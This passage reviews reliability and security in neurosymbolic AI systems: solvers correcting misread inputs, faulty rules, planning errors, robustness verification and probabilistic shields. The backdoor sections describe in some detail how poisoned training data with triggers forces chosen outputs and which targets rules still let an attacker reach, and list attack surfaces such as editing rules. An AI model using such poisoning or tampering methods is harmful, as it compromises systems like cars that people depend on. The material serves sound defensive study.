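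Missed hazards are more dangerous when the misses happen together. A car approaching a red light with a pedestrian in the road has two reasons to stop. If the extractor misses each 5% of the time and the misses are independent, it misses both only 0.25% of the time. If the misses always coincide, for example because low sun hides both the light and the pedestrian, it misses both 5% of the time, twenty times as often, and the second reason to stop adds no protection.

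### Passing on probabilities

A system can pass the inference layer either the network's best guess for each concept or the full probabilities. Suppose the extractor gives each of the 21 hazards a probability of 2% on one image. Its best guess is that none is present, so a layer that receives only best guesses infers with certainty that the car may go. A layer that receives the probabilities calculates a 35% chance that at least one hazard is present (again assuming independence), which is high enough to justify braking.

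Probabilities also let a solver use the rules to correct a reading. Suppose two sudoku cells in the same row each hold either a 1 or a 7. The network gives the first cell 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 7, and the second 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 7. Its best guess for both cells is 1, which breaks the rules. A solver that has the probabilities compares the two permitted readings. "7, 1" scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and "1, 7" scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the solver corrects the first cell to a 7.

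Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, measured the difference on 3,000 sudokus with about 36 handwritten clues each. Their network read 94.75% of the clues correctly, so one would expect it to read every clue correctly in about 14% of grids. The table shows the results when the solver could choose among the network's most probable readings for each clue. The last column is calculated from the other two.

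| Readings per clue | Solved correctly (%) | No solution exists (%) | Wrong solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 84.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 34.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 77.2 | 0.2 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 86.3 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 92.9 | 0 | 7.1 |

Giving the solver all nine readings of each clue also raised the share of correctly read clues to 99.7%, but it removed a useful warning. When the solver received only the best guess for each clue, nearly every misreading made the puzzle unsolvable, so a person could have stepped in. With all nine readings, one grid in fourteen was wrong but still obeyed every rule of sudoku. Three readings per clue combined the drawbacks of both approaches, since the solver could almost always find a solution but often lacked the digit it needed for the right one.

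The method relies on the network's probabilities matching how often it is right. When Mulamba and colleagues recalibrated the network, the share of puzzles solved rose from 92.9% to 94.3%. The search took about 0.8 seconds per puzzle, compared with 0.03 seconds when using only the network's best guesses.

With a stronger digit reader, which was right 99.4% of the time, the system solved 80.1% of the grids when the solver received only the best guess for each digit and 99.6% when it received probabilities. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023) recounts that the inventors of SATNet, an earlier sudoku system, put the "theoretical maximum" at 74.7% for a perfect solver with a 99.2% accurate reader. That is the chance of reading about 36 digits correctly, and it is a maximum only for a solver that must accept every digit as read. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*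 (2025) describes a system that learned the rules of sudoku from examples instead of having them written by hand. It used those rules to correct misread digits in 20% of grids, and it solved 93.3% of all grids.

### Which rules can correct a reading

Sudoku is an unusually favourable case for catching misread digits. Every cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so most misreadings cause a contradiction. Addition has no such redundancy when the total is unknown, because any digits have a valid sum. If a shop receipt shows the total as well as the prices, a misread price makes the sum disagree with the total, and the neural network's probabilities help identify which price to change.

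The driving rule is closer to addition. It permits every combination of red light and pedestrian, so it can never expose a missed pedestrian.

Errors also depend on how a system searches for a permitted reading. Konathala and colleagues made their layer fast by setting one variable at a time to the most probable value that earlier choices still allow. In the example with two sudoku cells, this method would accept the 1 in the first cell and then force the second cell to be a 7, giving the reading that scored 0.06. Starting with the second cell would have given the right answer. The output is always valid, but an early mistake can make the system reject a later reading that was correct and far more certain.

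Another test of the layer involved finding the lowest-cost route across maps from the game Warcraft II. On maps of 12 × 12 cells, the network alone produced a connected route 62.5% of the time and the lowest-cost route 59.7% of the time. The layer raised these figures to 100% and 78.7%. On maps of 30 × 30 cells, the network's figures were 6.4% and 5.1%. The layer again made every route connected, but only 12.1% had the lowest cost, and 40.5% came within 10% of it. The rules could repair a route that the network had nearly right, but they contain no information about which terrain has a high cost. A badly wrong route therefore usually became a connected but high-cost one.

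### When the rules mislead the network

Most experiments on neurosymbolic training assume that the rules are correct, so few directly measure the effects of faulty rules. The mechanism is still clear enough from how training is computed. As Sinha and colleagues point out, most frameworks train the network only through the final output, so an error in the rules directly affects the concepts the network learns. The effect is the same whether the error came from a person or from a language model that mistranslated the policy.

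Suppose a rule is *missing*. The car's knowledge allows "stop" only for a red light or a pedestrian, but the training data include images of a stop sign, labelled "stop". If the extractor correctly finds neither hazard in such an image and gives each a probability of 0.05, the probability of "stop" is about 0.10 and the loss is high. Training can lower the loss only by making the network report a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there. The push toward reporting a red light is about eleven times as strong as on the image from the first section, where the extractor already gave a red light a probability of 0.9. High loss on one group of images early in training might alert a developer to the missing rule, but that loss falls as the network learns to report the false hazard.

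An outdated rule can have the opposite effect. If a new law allows cars to turn right at a red light, new recordings will show cars doing so, labelled "go". The old rule allows "go" only when there is no red light, so training on these recordings teaches the network to classify the red light as absent. Updating the rule afterwards doesn't fix this, because the network has already learned the wrong concept and needs retraining.

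*Contradictory* rules are worse in a system that discards inconsistent combinations, as the reasoning layer's formula does. Suppose a car must stop for pedestrians, must never stop on a level crossing, and otherwise drives on. The rules permit no action when a pedestrian is on a level crossing, so the layer gives that situation a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the extractor assigns a probability of 90% to the pedestrian and 99% to the crossing, the calculation is as follows.

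| Situation | Probability | Permitted action | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 0.891 | none | 0 |
| Pedestrian, no crossing | 0.009 | stop | 0.08 |
| Crossing, no pedestrian | 0.099 | go | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0.001 | go | 0.01 |

The car drives on with a probability of 0.92 because the rules treat the most likely situation as impossible. If the rules contradicted each other in every situation, the formula would divide by zero and the fault would at least be obvious. A developer can find partial contradictions before training by using a solver to search for a situation in which no action is permitted, but the solver can't detect missing rules.

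### Why correct rules make some concepts harder to learn

A network trained with correct rules can still be much worse at recognising some concepts than others. *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024) calls this a *learning imbalance* and gives the example of a network that learns to read digits from pairs of images labelled only with the larger of the two digits.

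If all digits are equally common, zero is the hardest to learn from the maximum of two digits. Misreading a 0 as a 1 changes the maximum only when the other digit is also 0, so the error shows up in training one time in ten. Misreading a 9 as an 8 shows up nine times in ten, because it changes the maximum unless the other digit is also 9.

The result depends on the data as well as the rule. If all ten maxima are equally common, a tenth of the pairs must have the label 0, which means both digits are zeros. About 32% of all digits (the square root of 0.1) must then be zeros, and about 5% must be nines. The table shows how many training labels a network would get wrong if it misread one in ten zeros, or one in ten nines, and made no other mistakes.

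| Training data | Reads one in ten 0s as 1 | Reads one in ten 9s as 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits equally common | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| All maxima equally common | 1.9% | 1.0% |

In the first row, a developer who saw 99.8% accuracy on the labels would have little reason to suspect that the network misreads a tenth of all zeros. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for each digit from the error on the labels. The bound is loosest for zero in the first case, but zero becomes the easiest digit in the second. When they trained a network on equally common digits, it was indeed least accurate on zeros.

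Unlike the familiar problem of rare examples, this imbalance can appear even when every digit is equally common. The usual remedies require the frequency of each digit, which the labels don't show directly. Wang and colleagues work it out from the frequencies of the labels. If 1% of the labels are 0, then 10% of the digits must be zeros, because both digits have to be 0 to produce that label. The share of the label 1 then gives the share of ones, and so on. They use these estimates either to choose better provisional labels during training or to adjust the finished network's predictions. Accuracy improved by up to 14% over strong existing methods. The estimates assume that the images in each pair are drawn independently, which is true of shuffled digits but much less so of objects on a street.

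The driving rule creates a similar imbalance. Missing a pedestrian leads to the wrong action only when there is no red light. If most pedestrians in the recordings are crossing in front of cars waiting at a red light, the labels do little to train the model to recognize pedestrians.

### Planning over perceived facts

Errors have more chances to accumulate when a system acts repeatedly. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) compares two ways of using vision-language models to plan. In the direct approach, the model looks at an image and chooses the next action. In the symbolic approach, the model only answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl, and a classical planner works out the actions from the answers. The model also checks each action's preconditions before the action and its effects afterwards. If a check fails, the model answers all the questions again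 and the planner makes a new plan.

One set of tasks involved stacking coloured blocks and the other involved household chores in a simulator, with 25 tasks at each difficulty level. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five open models and four variants of each approach.

| Tasks | Symbolic planner | Direct planning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocks, medium | 47 | 6 |
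| Blocks, hard | 24 | 1 |
| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |

Overall, the symbolic approach solved 46% of the block tasks, compared with 9% for the alternative, but only 5% of the household tasks, compared with 34%. The planner was equally exact in both settings, but the facts it worked from were less accurate in the household. The better models were almost always right about whether one block was on or beside another. In the household, even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else.

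An attempt at a task can require up to 120 such answers, and one wrong answer can make it fail. If all 120 had to be right and errors were independent, 99% accuracy per answer would give a 30% chance of success, and 95% accuracy would give 0.2%. The real system does better than this because it can recover from some mistakes by replanning, but it can't recover from all of them. If the model wrongly reports that a condition is false, the planner may find no way to the goal, and if it wrongly reports that one is true, the agent keeps attempting an action that cannot work. Giving the model information about its earlier failed attempts made little difference.

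The direct planners' success on household tasks is less impressive than it looks. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, its success rate stayed at 24% on household tasks but fell from 16% to 4% on block tasks. Both approaches also received information from the simulator about objects out of view, so the model could apparently complete many chores using the text and general knowledge of how people do them. This ability is useful in an ordinary kitchen, but it would be a poor basis for trusting the model in an unusual scene.

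The five models date from 2025, although GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. More recent models probably answer the household questions more accurately. Because the errors multiply, a small improvement in each answer could help the symbolic approach a great deal.

### Checks that withhold answers

Developers often respond to accumulating errors by adding more checks. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) benchmarks six such checks around a language model that extracts records. Voting among several outputs and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover lost accuracy.

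Amazon's policy checker involved a similar trade-off. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals but also eliminated almost half of the correct ones. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the share of all records that come out usable and correct, and improving the first extraction before adding checks, because that step limits what the whole system can produce.

Replacing generated values with deterministic lookups helped more than the additional checks. For example, a program can look up a product's code in the catalogue by name instead of having the model generate it. The catalogue contains the right code even if the model never generates it, whereas a vote among the model's outputs can only select a code the model has generated.

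## Attacks, and proofs of robustness

The last section treated errors as random because they were accidental, but an attacker chooses which errors to cause. Someone who wants a car to drive through a red light only needs the extractor to misread certain images in a particular way. A network that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data may fail every time on data prepared to fool it.

Attackers can alter a network's inputs once it is in use, or tamper with its training data. The network remains vulnerable to both attacks even when rules are added. Chen and Zhao (2025) make this point in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* about a hybrid in which a network predicts attributes and a circuit of sums and products derives the answer from them. But rules limit the possible outputs, so they might keep an attack on the network from corrupting the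 system's answer.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker implants through the training data. When an image contains a particular mark, the *trigger*, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so accuracy on them stays high.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested whether rules mitigate backdoor attacks. Their attacker supplies training data, adds a trigger to 10% of the images and gives those images false labels, but cannot change the rules or the training procedure. They compared DeepProbLog with plain neural networks on four tasks, training every model from five random seeds. Both kinds of model had the same image encoder, data and training settings, and differed only in the last stage, where the plain network used a learned layer to produce the answer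 directly and DeepProbLog used concepts and rules.

In two of the tasks, the model receives an image of one digit and a second digit as a plain number, the *context*, which the attacker can't change. It must output their sum or product. Three of the four kinds of trigger worked on these tasks. On addition, these three made the plain network output the attacker's chosen sum 84.0% to 99.9% of the time, and DeepProbLog at most 10.1% of the time.

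The results for multiplication were more mixed. When the attacker wanted a product of 0, the same triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time against both models. When the attacker wanted 13, the triggers succeeded 60% to 89% of the time against the plain network and never against DeepProbLog.

### Which answers an attacker can reach

A trigger can change only what the network reads in the image. The rules then combine that reading with a context digit the attacker doesn't control. Corallo and colleagues define the *reachability* of a target answer *t* as

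$$R(t) = \max_{z} \; \Pr_{c}\big[K(z, c) = t\big]$$

Here *z* is the concept the trigger makes the network output, *c* is the context, and *K*(*z*, *c*) is the answer the rules derive from *z* and *c*. Reachability is the share of cases in which the best possible false reading leads to the target.

Suppose the target is a sum of 13 and the trigger makes the network read every image as a 7. The rules then give 13 only if the context digit is 6, which happens about one time in ten. Reading every image as an 8 requires a context digit of 5 instead, which is about as likely. Mixing several readings doesn't help either, because the context digit isn't an input to the network, so the network can't match its reading to it. For a product of 0, reachability is 100%, because once the network reads a 0, every context digit gives the target. For a product of 13, reachability is zero, because no two digits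 multiply to 13.

The remaining tasks use clothes and driving scenes. The table shows how often the three triggers that worked on arithmetic forced each target answer.

| Attacker's target | Reachability (%) | Success on plain network (%) | Success on DeepProbLog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 13 | 10.5 | 84.0–99.9 | 8.2–10.1 |
| Product of 0 | 100 | 92.7–99.9 | 91.3–99.9 |
| Product of 24 | 10.2 | 80.3–89.6 | 6.7–10.0 |
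| Product of 13 | 0 | 59.9–89.4 | 0 |
| Clothes: "bag" | 81.2 | 98.9–99.9 | 80.2–81.6 |
| Clothes: "T-shirt" | 60.5 | 98.0–99.4 | 57.8–58.8 |
| Driving: "forward" | 100 | 51.2–97.9 | 58.5–97.3 |
| Driving: "forward" and "stop" | 0 | 42.2–99.7 | 0 |

The low rates on addition probably overstate the attack. The fourth trigger had no real effect on arithmetic, even against the plain network, yet its published success rates there are 10.2% for a sum of 9, 5.9% for a sum of 13 and 19.0% for a product of 0. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 have a sum of 9, 6 have a sum of 13 and 19 have a product of 0. The figures therefore seem to include images whose correct answer was already the target, although the stated definition excludes them. This barely affects the comparison between the two models, but a 10% success rate for a sum of 9 is what we would expect without any attack.

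In the clothing task, the model must identify an item that goes with a given context item. The rules require the two to suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. A bag goes with everything except another bag, so nine of the ten context items allow "bag" as an answer. A T-shirt goes with only four: trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags. In one breakdown by context item, the T-shirt trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time with these four and never with the other six.

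The four context items compatible with "T-shirt" make up about 60% of the contexts in the test data, and the attacks succeeded nearly that often. A developer who treated all ten items as equally common would put the reachability of "T-shirt" at only 40%. Reachability is useful because developers can calculate it before training anything, but they need realistic estimates of how often each item will appear where the system runs.

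All 21 concepts in the driving task come from the image, so no context is outside the attacker's control, and an action is either fully reachable or impossible. The rules completely blocked the contradictory pair "forward" and "stop". But an attacker who wants a crash would choose "forward" alone, and against that target DeepProbLog did no better than the plain network. Because no rule prohibited it, the triggers could also force an answer with no action at all, which never occurs in the clean data.

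### When any wrong answer will do

Corallo and colleagues also tested attackers who only want the output to be wrong. In these tests, the false labels shifted each answer to the next one in the list.

| Task | Success on plain network (%) | Success on DeepProbLog (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56–98 | 83–93 |
| Multiplication | 80–91 | 1–52 |
| Clothes | 98–100 | 74–78 |
| Driving | 44–95 | 43–96 |

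(The ranges again leave out the fourth trigger, which did nothing on arithmetic, was erratic on clothes, and fell within the ranges on driving.)

The rules gave no consistent protection on addition. Raising every sum by one is the same as reading every digit one too high, which the rules of addition allow unless the digit is a 9. Multiplication is different because, for instance, adding one to a multiple of 4 does not give another multiple of 4. With most context digits, no false reading can explain the false label, so the network has trouble learning a false reading.

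The network can learn the trigger despite the reasoning layer. When Corallo and colleagues examined the encoder inside DeepProbLog on addition, the triggered images already formed their own cluster with 1% of the training data poisoned, earlier than in the plain network. The rules only stopped the network's misreading of those images from producing the target answer. A developer who later reuses the extractor with other rules, as when the car's extractor is used in the ambulance, may therefore make the attacker's target reachable without changing the network.

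### Other parts an attacker could target

These experiments cover one framework, one image per question, and an attacker who can falsify only the final labels. If each question had two images to add, a trigger in each could produce a 6 and a 7, and the ceiling of one in ten would no longer apply. An attacker who could also falsify concept labels would probably do better, as Corallo and colleagues acknowledge.

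Parmar (2026), as summarised by Corallo and colleagues, argues that neurosymbolic systems are not inherently safe and models them as attack surfaces with five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration, and data. The backdoor experiments poison the data and cause damage through perception, so they do not cover the other three layers.

Knowledge may be the most tempting of these to attack, because someone who can delete "or a pedestrian" from the driving rule needs no trigger, and every resulting decision follows validly from the edited rule. If a language model writes the rules, tampering with the source document might be enough. An attack on reasoning could present a case so complex that the solver runs out of time, leaving safety dependent on the system's default behavior. Orchestration presumably includes the software that passes information between components.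 In the addition task, that software delivers the context digit, and an attacker who could change the digit would no longer face the 10% limit. Parmar's list is a threat model and doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

Some systems use rules specifically as a defence. Corallo and colleagues mention two, one for recognising traffic signs and one for detecting events in data streams. Both systems show that well-chosen knowledge can help on a particular task, but not that ordinary neurosymbolic systems are robust.

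### Proving that small changes don't matter

Testing against four known triggers can't rule out others. Verification aims to prove a property for infinitely many inputs at once, usually *local robustness*. The verifier takes one image and a limit ε, and tries to prove that the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε.

A proof of robustness to pixel changes of at most ε does not cover fog, a tilted sign or a different street. It also does not rule out a backdoor, because a visible patch changes a few pixels by far more than ε.

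*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended robustness proofs from neural networks to networks with a reasoning layer. The method replaces each pixel value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. If a neuron computes 2*u* − *v*, with *u* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *v* between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound for every concept probability. A reasoning layer like DeepProbLog's is also a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the intervals can be carried through the rules in the same way.

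Their main example uses two networks that look at the same dashcam image. One reports a red light or a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require braking if either hazard is present, so the probability that the system obeys them is

$$b + a\,(1 - r)(1 - f)$$

where *b* is the probability of braking, *a* of accelerating, *r* of a red light and *f* of a car in front. Suppose that, over all permitted changes to the image, *b* lies between 0.6 and 0.9, *a* between 0.1 and 0.4, *r* between 0.3 and 0.4, and *f* between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bound is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. The upper bound is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.152, which is impossible for a probability.

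The bounds are too wide because the intervals don't record that the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1. With that constraint, the range is 0.792 to 0.963. The wider bounds are still safe to use. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the lower bound stays above 0.5, and here the lower bound is 0.648. With wide bounds, though, a verifier sometimes can't prove a true statement.

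Exact bounds through the rules are much harder to compute. The highest and lowest values always occur when each concept probability is at one end of its interval, but with 21 concepts there are more than two million combinations to check. In the published version of the paper, Manginas and colleagues prove that a yes-or-no form of this problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, this means searching through many candidates when evaluating even one can require solving a hard counting problem.

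They measured how many robustness proofs are lost by using the shortcut on sums of handwritten digits, with a small network of two convolutional and two ordinary layers. The table shows the share of test sums that each method proved robust to changes of up to 0.001 per pixel.

| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout (%) | Exact calculation through the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60 | 90.60 |
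| 3 | 86.11 | 86.17 |
| 4 | 81.21 | 81.33 |
| 5 | 76.67 | 78.31 |

The two methods differ very little, and most of the decline comes from having more digits that can fail. If 90.6% of two-digit sums pass and digits fail independently, about 95.2% of single digits pass, which predicts 78% for five digits. So robustness falls with each extra digit, as accuracy does. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact calculation didn't finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours. Marabou, a solver-based verifier that gives exact answers, needed 314 seconds per image for the digit network without any rules.

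For the driving example, Manginas and colleagues used real dashcam images of 240 × 320 pixels and two six-layer networks. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change per pixel | Images proved robust (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8 |
| 0.00005 | 92.7 |
| 0.0001 | 82.6 |
| 0.0005 | 6.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that, so the proofs cover only changes too small for such an image to record. The zero in the last row means that this method couldn't rule out attacks of that size, not that such attacks exist.

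Another limitation is that the property only requires the two networks' outputs to be consistent with each other under the rules. If a change to the image makes one network fail to detect a red light and the other output "accelerate", the rules still hold with a probability close to 1, so the verifier would correctly certify the image even though the car would drive through the red light.

Larger limits are possible when developers train networks with verification in mind, which Manginas and colleagues suggest as a next step. The digit reader trained with quantitative linear logic, for instance, was proved robust on nearly half of its test images at a limit of 0.2. Developers can also change the network's building blocks. *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that replace multiplications with logic gates. These networks are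 sparse and already close to the formulas that solvers accept.

### Properties that need a network to state them

A property such as "the car slows down whenever a stop sign is in view" seems impossible to verify, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a stop sign looks like from every angle and in any light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that with such a definition, the car wouldn't need machine learning to recognize stop signs.

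Their solution is to train a second network, the *specification network*, whose only job is to detect stop signs. If *f* is the network that drives and *g* the specification network, the property becomes

$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{yes, then } f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

for every possible image *x*. Xie and colleagues turn each neuron of both networks into a small equation, add the property in negated form, and pass everything to a modified version of Marabou. If no solution exists, the property holds for all images. Otherwise, the solution is an image on which *g* reports a stop sign and *f* doesn't slow down.

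Xie and colleagues tested their verifier on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using very small networks. In the simplest traffic-sign test, the main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each and took only 256 numbers as input. The verifier had to prove that whenever the specification network recognised a certain sign, the main network gave the same answer. On a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per task, it proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For digits, it found a counterexample every time except once, when it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had low resolution.

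Xie and colleagues also tested whether a network is confident on familiar-looking inputs, and whether two networks compute nearly the same function. Every network failed both tests, on both digits and traffic signs. These failures count only weakly against the networks, because training did not encourage either property and a proof over all possible inputs is a demanding standard. Many counterexamples in such verification are images that no camera would produce. Xie and colleagues propose using another network to exclude unfamiliar images, but the property then depends on one more learned component.

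A proof of this kind is only as good as the grounding of *g*, just as a proof about pedestrians was useless for the car with a reasoning shortcut. If the specification network recognises 95 of 100 real stop signs, the proof guarantees braking for only those 95. This is one practical reason Marra and colleagues name the alignment of meaning between neural and symbolic components as one of the field's two major challenges.

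Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network being verified, preferably with a different design, so that the two don't share systematic errors. The same advice applies to attacks, because if both networks learned from the same poisoned images, a trigger could hide the stop sign from both, and the property would still be true. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks, which would at least separate the party that defines "stop sign" from the party that wants to pass the test.

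### Shields

Verification happens before a system is used, while a *shield* checks each action against a safety rule as the system runs. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

The original kind simply rejects any action that breaks the rule. This requires definite facts, and a car with noisy sensors has only probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that uses those probabilities directly. A ProbLog program computes how likely each action is to be safe, and the shield adjusts the agent's own preferences accordingly:

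$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in situation *s* before shielding, and π⁺ is the probability after shielding. Suppose the agent would go with probability 0.7 and stop with probability 0.3, and the extractor puts the probability that a pedestrian is present at 0.9. Stopping is certainly safe, and going is safe only if nobody is there, so the weights are 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for going and 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for stopping. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the agent goes with probability of about 0.19.

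That is a large reduction, but it still means driving at a likely pedestrian almost one time in five. If the agent's original probability of going had been 99%, the shielded probability would be 0.91. An action the agent gives zero probability stays at zero, however safe it is. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the occasional unsafe action as an advantage, because agents can learn from it and rejecting unsafe actions limits what they can explore. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a road a developer would want a hard cut-off as well.

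The shield also depends on perception. If the extractor misses the pedestrian and reports a probability of 0.01, the shield lowers the probability that the car goes only from 0.7 to 0.698. A backdoor that removes pedestrians from the extracted concepts would disable the shield in the same way. A shield that uses the same extractor as the driving system does not provide an independent check, but one with a separate sensor might.

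Shields can also fail by looking only one step ahead. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. If a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead, the next tenth of a second is safe because the car covers only 1.4 metres, but the collision is already unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that probabilistic logic shields normally evaluate only the next low-level action. Developers can write future steps into the logic program, but doing so exactly may be cumbersome. The paper instead applies shields to *options*, which are actions that span many steps, such as crossing a junction.

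### DARPA's assurance programme

The largest promises about robustness come from a military programme. In June 2022, DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked for proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR. It argued that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems allow assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. According to GovAlpha's listing of the call, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, the programme aims to develop better hybrid algorithms and evidence-based techniques for judging them, tested on military tasks where autonomy and assurance are critical.

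DARPA selected four teams for a three-phase programme, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*. SRI's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, explains that ANSR's definition of a trustworthy system includes robustness to adversarial changes. That requirement is stricter than accuracy or validity, and DeepProbLog would not have met it in the backdoor tests. The call for proposals and the selection of teams came before the funded research, so they show what DARPA hoped hybrids would achieve, not that any hybrid has achieved it.

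In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), programme manager Alvaro Velasquez informally describes trust as confidence that an autonomous system can perform an "underspecified task". This sensibly describes what soldiers need, but it is awkward for verification because a verifier can prove only completely specified properties.

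## How hybrid systems compare with purely neural ones

A fair test of whether rules make a system more trustworthy needs two systems that differ only in whether they use rules. Corallo and colleagues designed their backdoor experiments this way, but they studied only one kind of attack. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared matched systems on accuracy, resistance to attacks and to accidental corruption of the input, calibration, fairness and interpretability, and found that neither type did better overall.

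### The same network with and without a program

The experiments used Scallop, the framework that saves time by keeping only the *k* most probable ways of reaching each answer. In each task, both systems started with the same kind of neural network for images or sound. The purely neural system then used further learned layers to produce the answer, while the hybrid passed its concepts to a short Scallop program. The tasks were:

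- adding two, three or five handwritten digits
- counting how many of two, three or five images show a 3 or a 4
- sorting small photographs (CIFAR-10) into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, using a table of eleven concepts such as "has wheels"
- identifying eleven kinds of leaf by shape, edge and texture, with 40 images of each kind
- deciding whether a line connects two dots (Pathfinder), with one concept for each pixel and one for each link between neighbouring pixels
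- recognising thirteen spoken words from their phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.

The attacker knew everything about the system, including its program, and searched step by step for small changes to the input that would cause an error. Richards and colleagues report the share of accuracy lost to this attack and to corruptions such as fog and blur. The table shows the accuracy that remains, calculated from those shares. Each cell gives the neural system first and the hybrid with *k* = 3 second, in per cent. The size of the permitted changes differs between tasks, so the attack figures cannot be compared across tasks.

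| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted input | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 / 98.6 | 90.5 / 94.2 | 61.2 / 78.9 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5 / 97.8 | 79.9 / 91.3 | 50.4 / 63.3 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 0.3 / 86.3 | 11.8 / 50.2 | 34.5 / 3.0 |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5 / 98.1 | 66.9 / 89.3 | 70.4 / 83.9 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
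| Photographs | 77.2 / 71.3 | 2.2 / 4.1 | 62.1 / 58.0 | 12.7 / 16.4 |
| Leaves | 86.3 / 81.8 | 34.5 / 24.1 | 60.2 / 57.5 | 6.6 / 7.5 |
| Connected dots | 72.6 / 73.4 | 20.8 / 0.7 | not reported | 3.6 / 3.8 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 29.0 / 11.1 | not reported | 4.7 / 8.4 |

The hybrid did far better than the neural system at summing five digits, but the neural system never learned the task, partly because some totals are very rare. If all digits are equally common, 6% of sums come to 22 and only one in 100,000 comes to 0. The neural system has to learn each of the 46 totals from examples, whereas the hybrid's program already contains addition. Having the rule is a real advantage, but we can learn little about robustness from comparing the hybrid with a network that is wrong 72% of the time.

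Counting 3s and 4s in five images is a fairer test, because both systems were about equally accurate before the attack. Afterward, the hybrid's accuracy was 89.3% and the neural system's was 66.9%. This is probably because the neural system's later layers combine 1,024 numbers from each image, so an attacker can add up many tiny changes, while an attacker on the hybrid has to change which digit the network reads. The hybrid's accuracy against the best possible attack could be lower than 89.3%, because a step-by-step search can miss violations, as it did with the digit readers trained with fuzzy logic.

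### Rules that don't fit the pictures

The hybrid lost about six points of accuracy on the photographs, and its table of concepts may explain the drop. In the table, a deer differs from a horse only in the entry "has antlers", and a cat differs from a dog only in "has retractable claws". Most female deer have no antlers, and cats rarely show their claws in photographs. To label a doe correctly, the network has to report antlers that aren't there. The table describes animals in general reasonably well, but the program applies it to individual pictures.

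By Richards and colleagues' own figures, three of the four hybrids they trained were slightly more accurate than the neural system on photographs under attack, although they write that the neural system stayed ahead. The order hardly matters, because the accuracies were 2% to 4% and guessing would give 10%.

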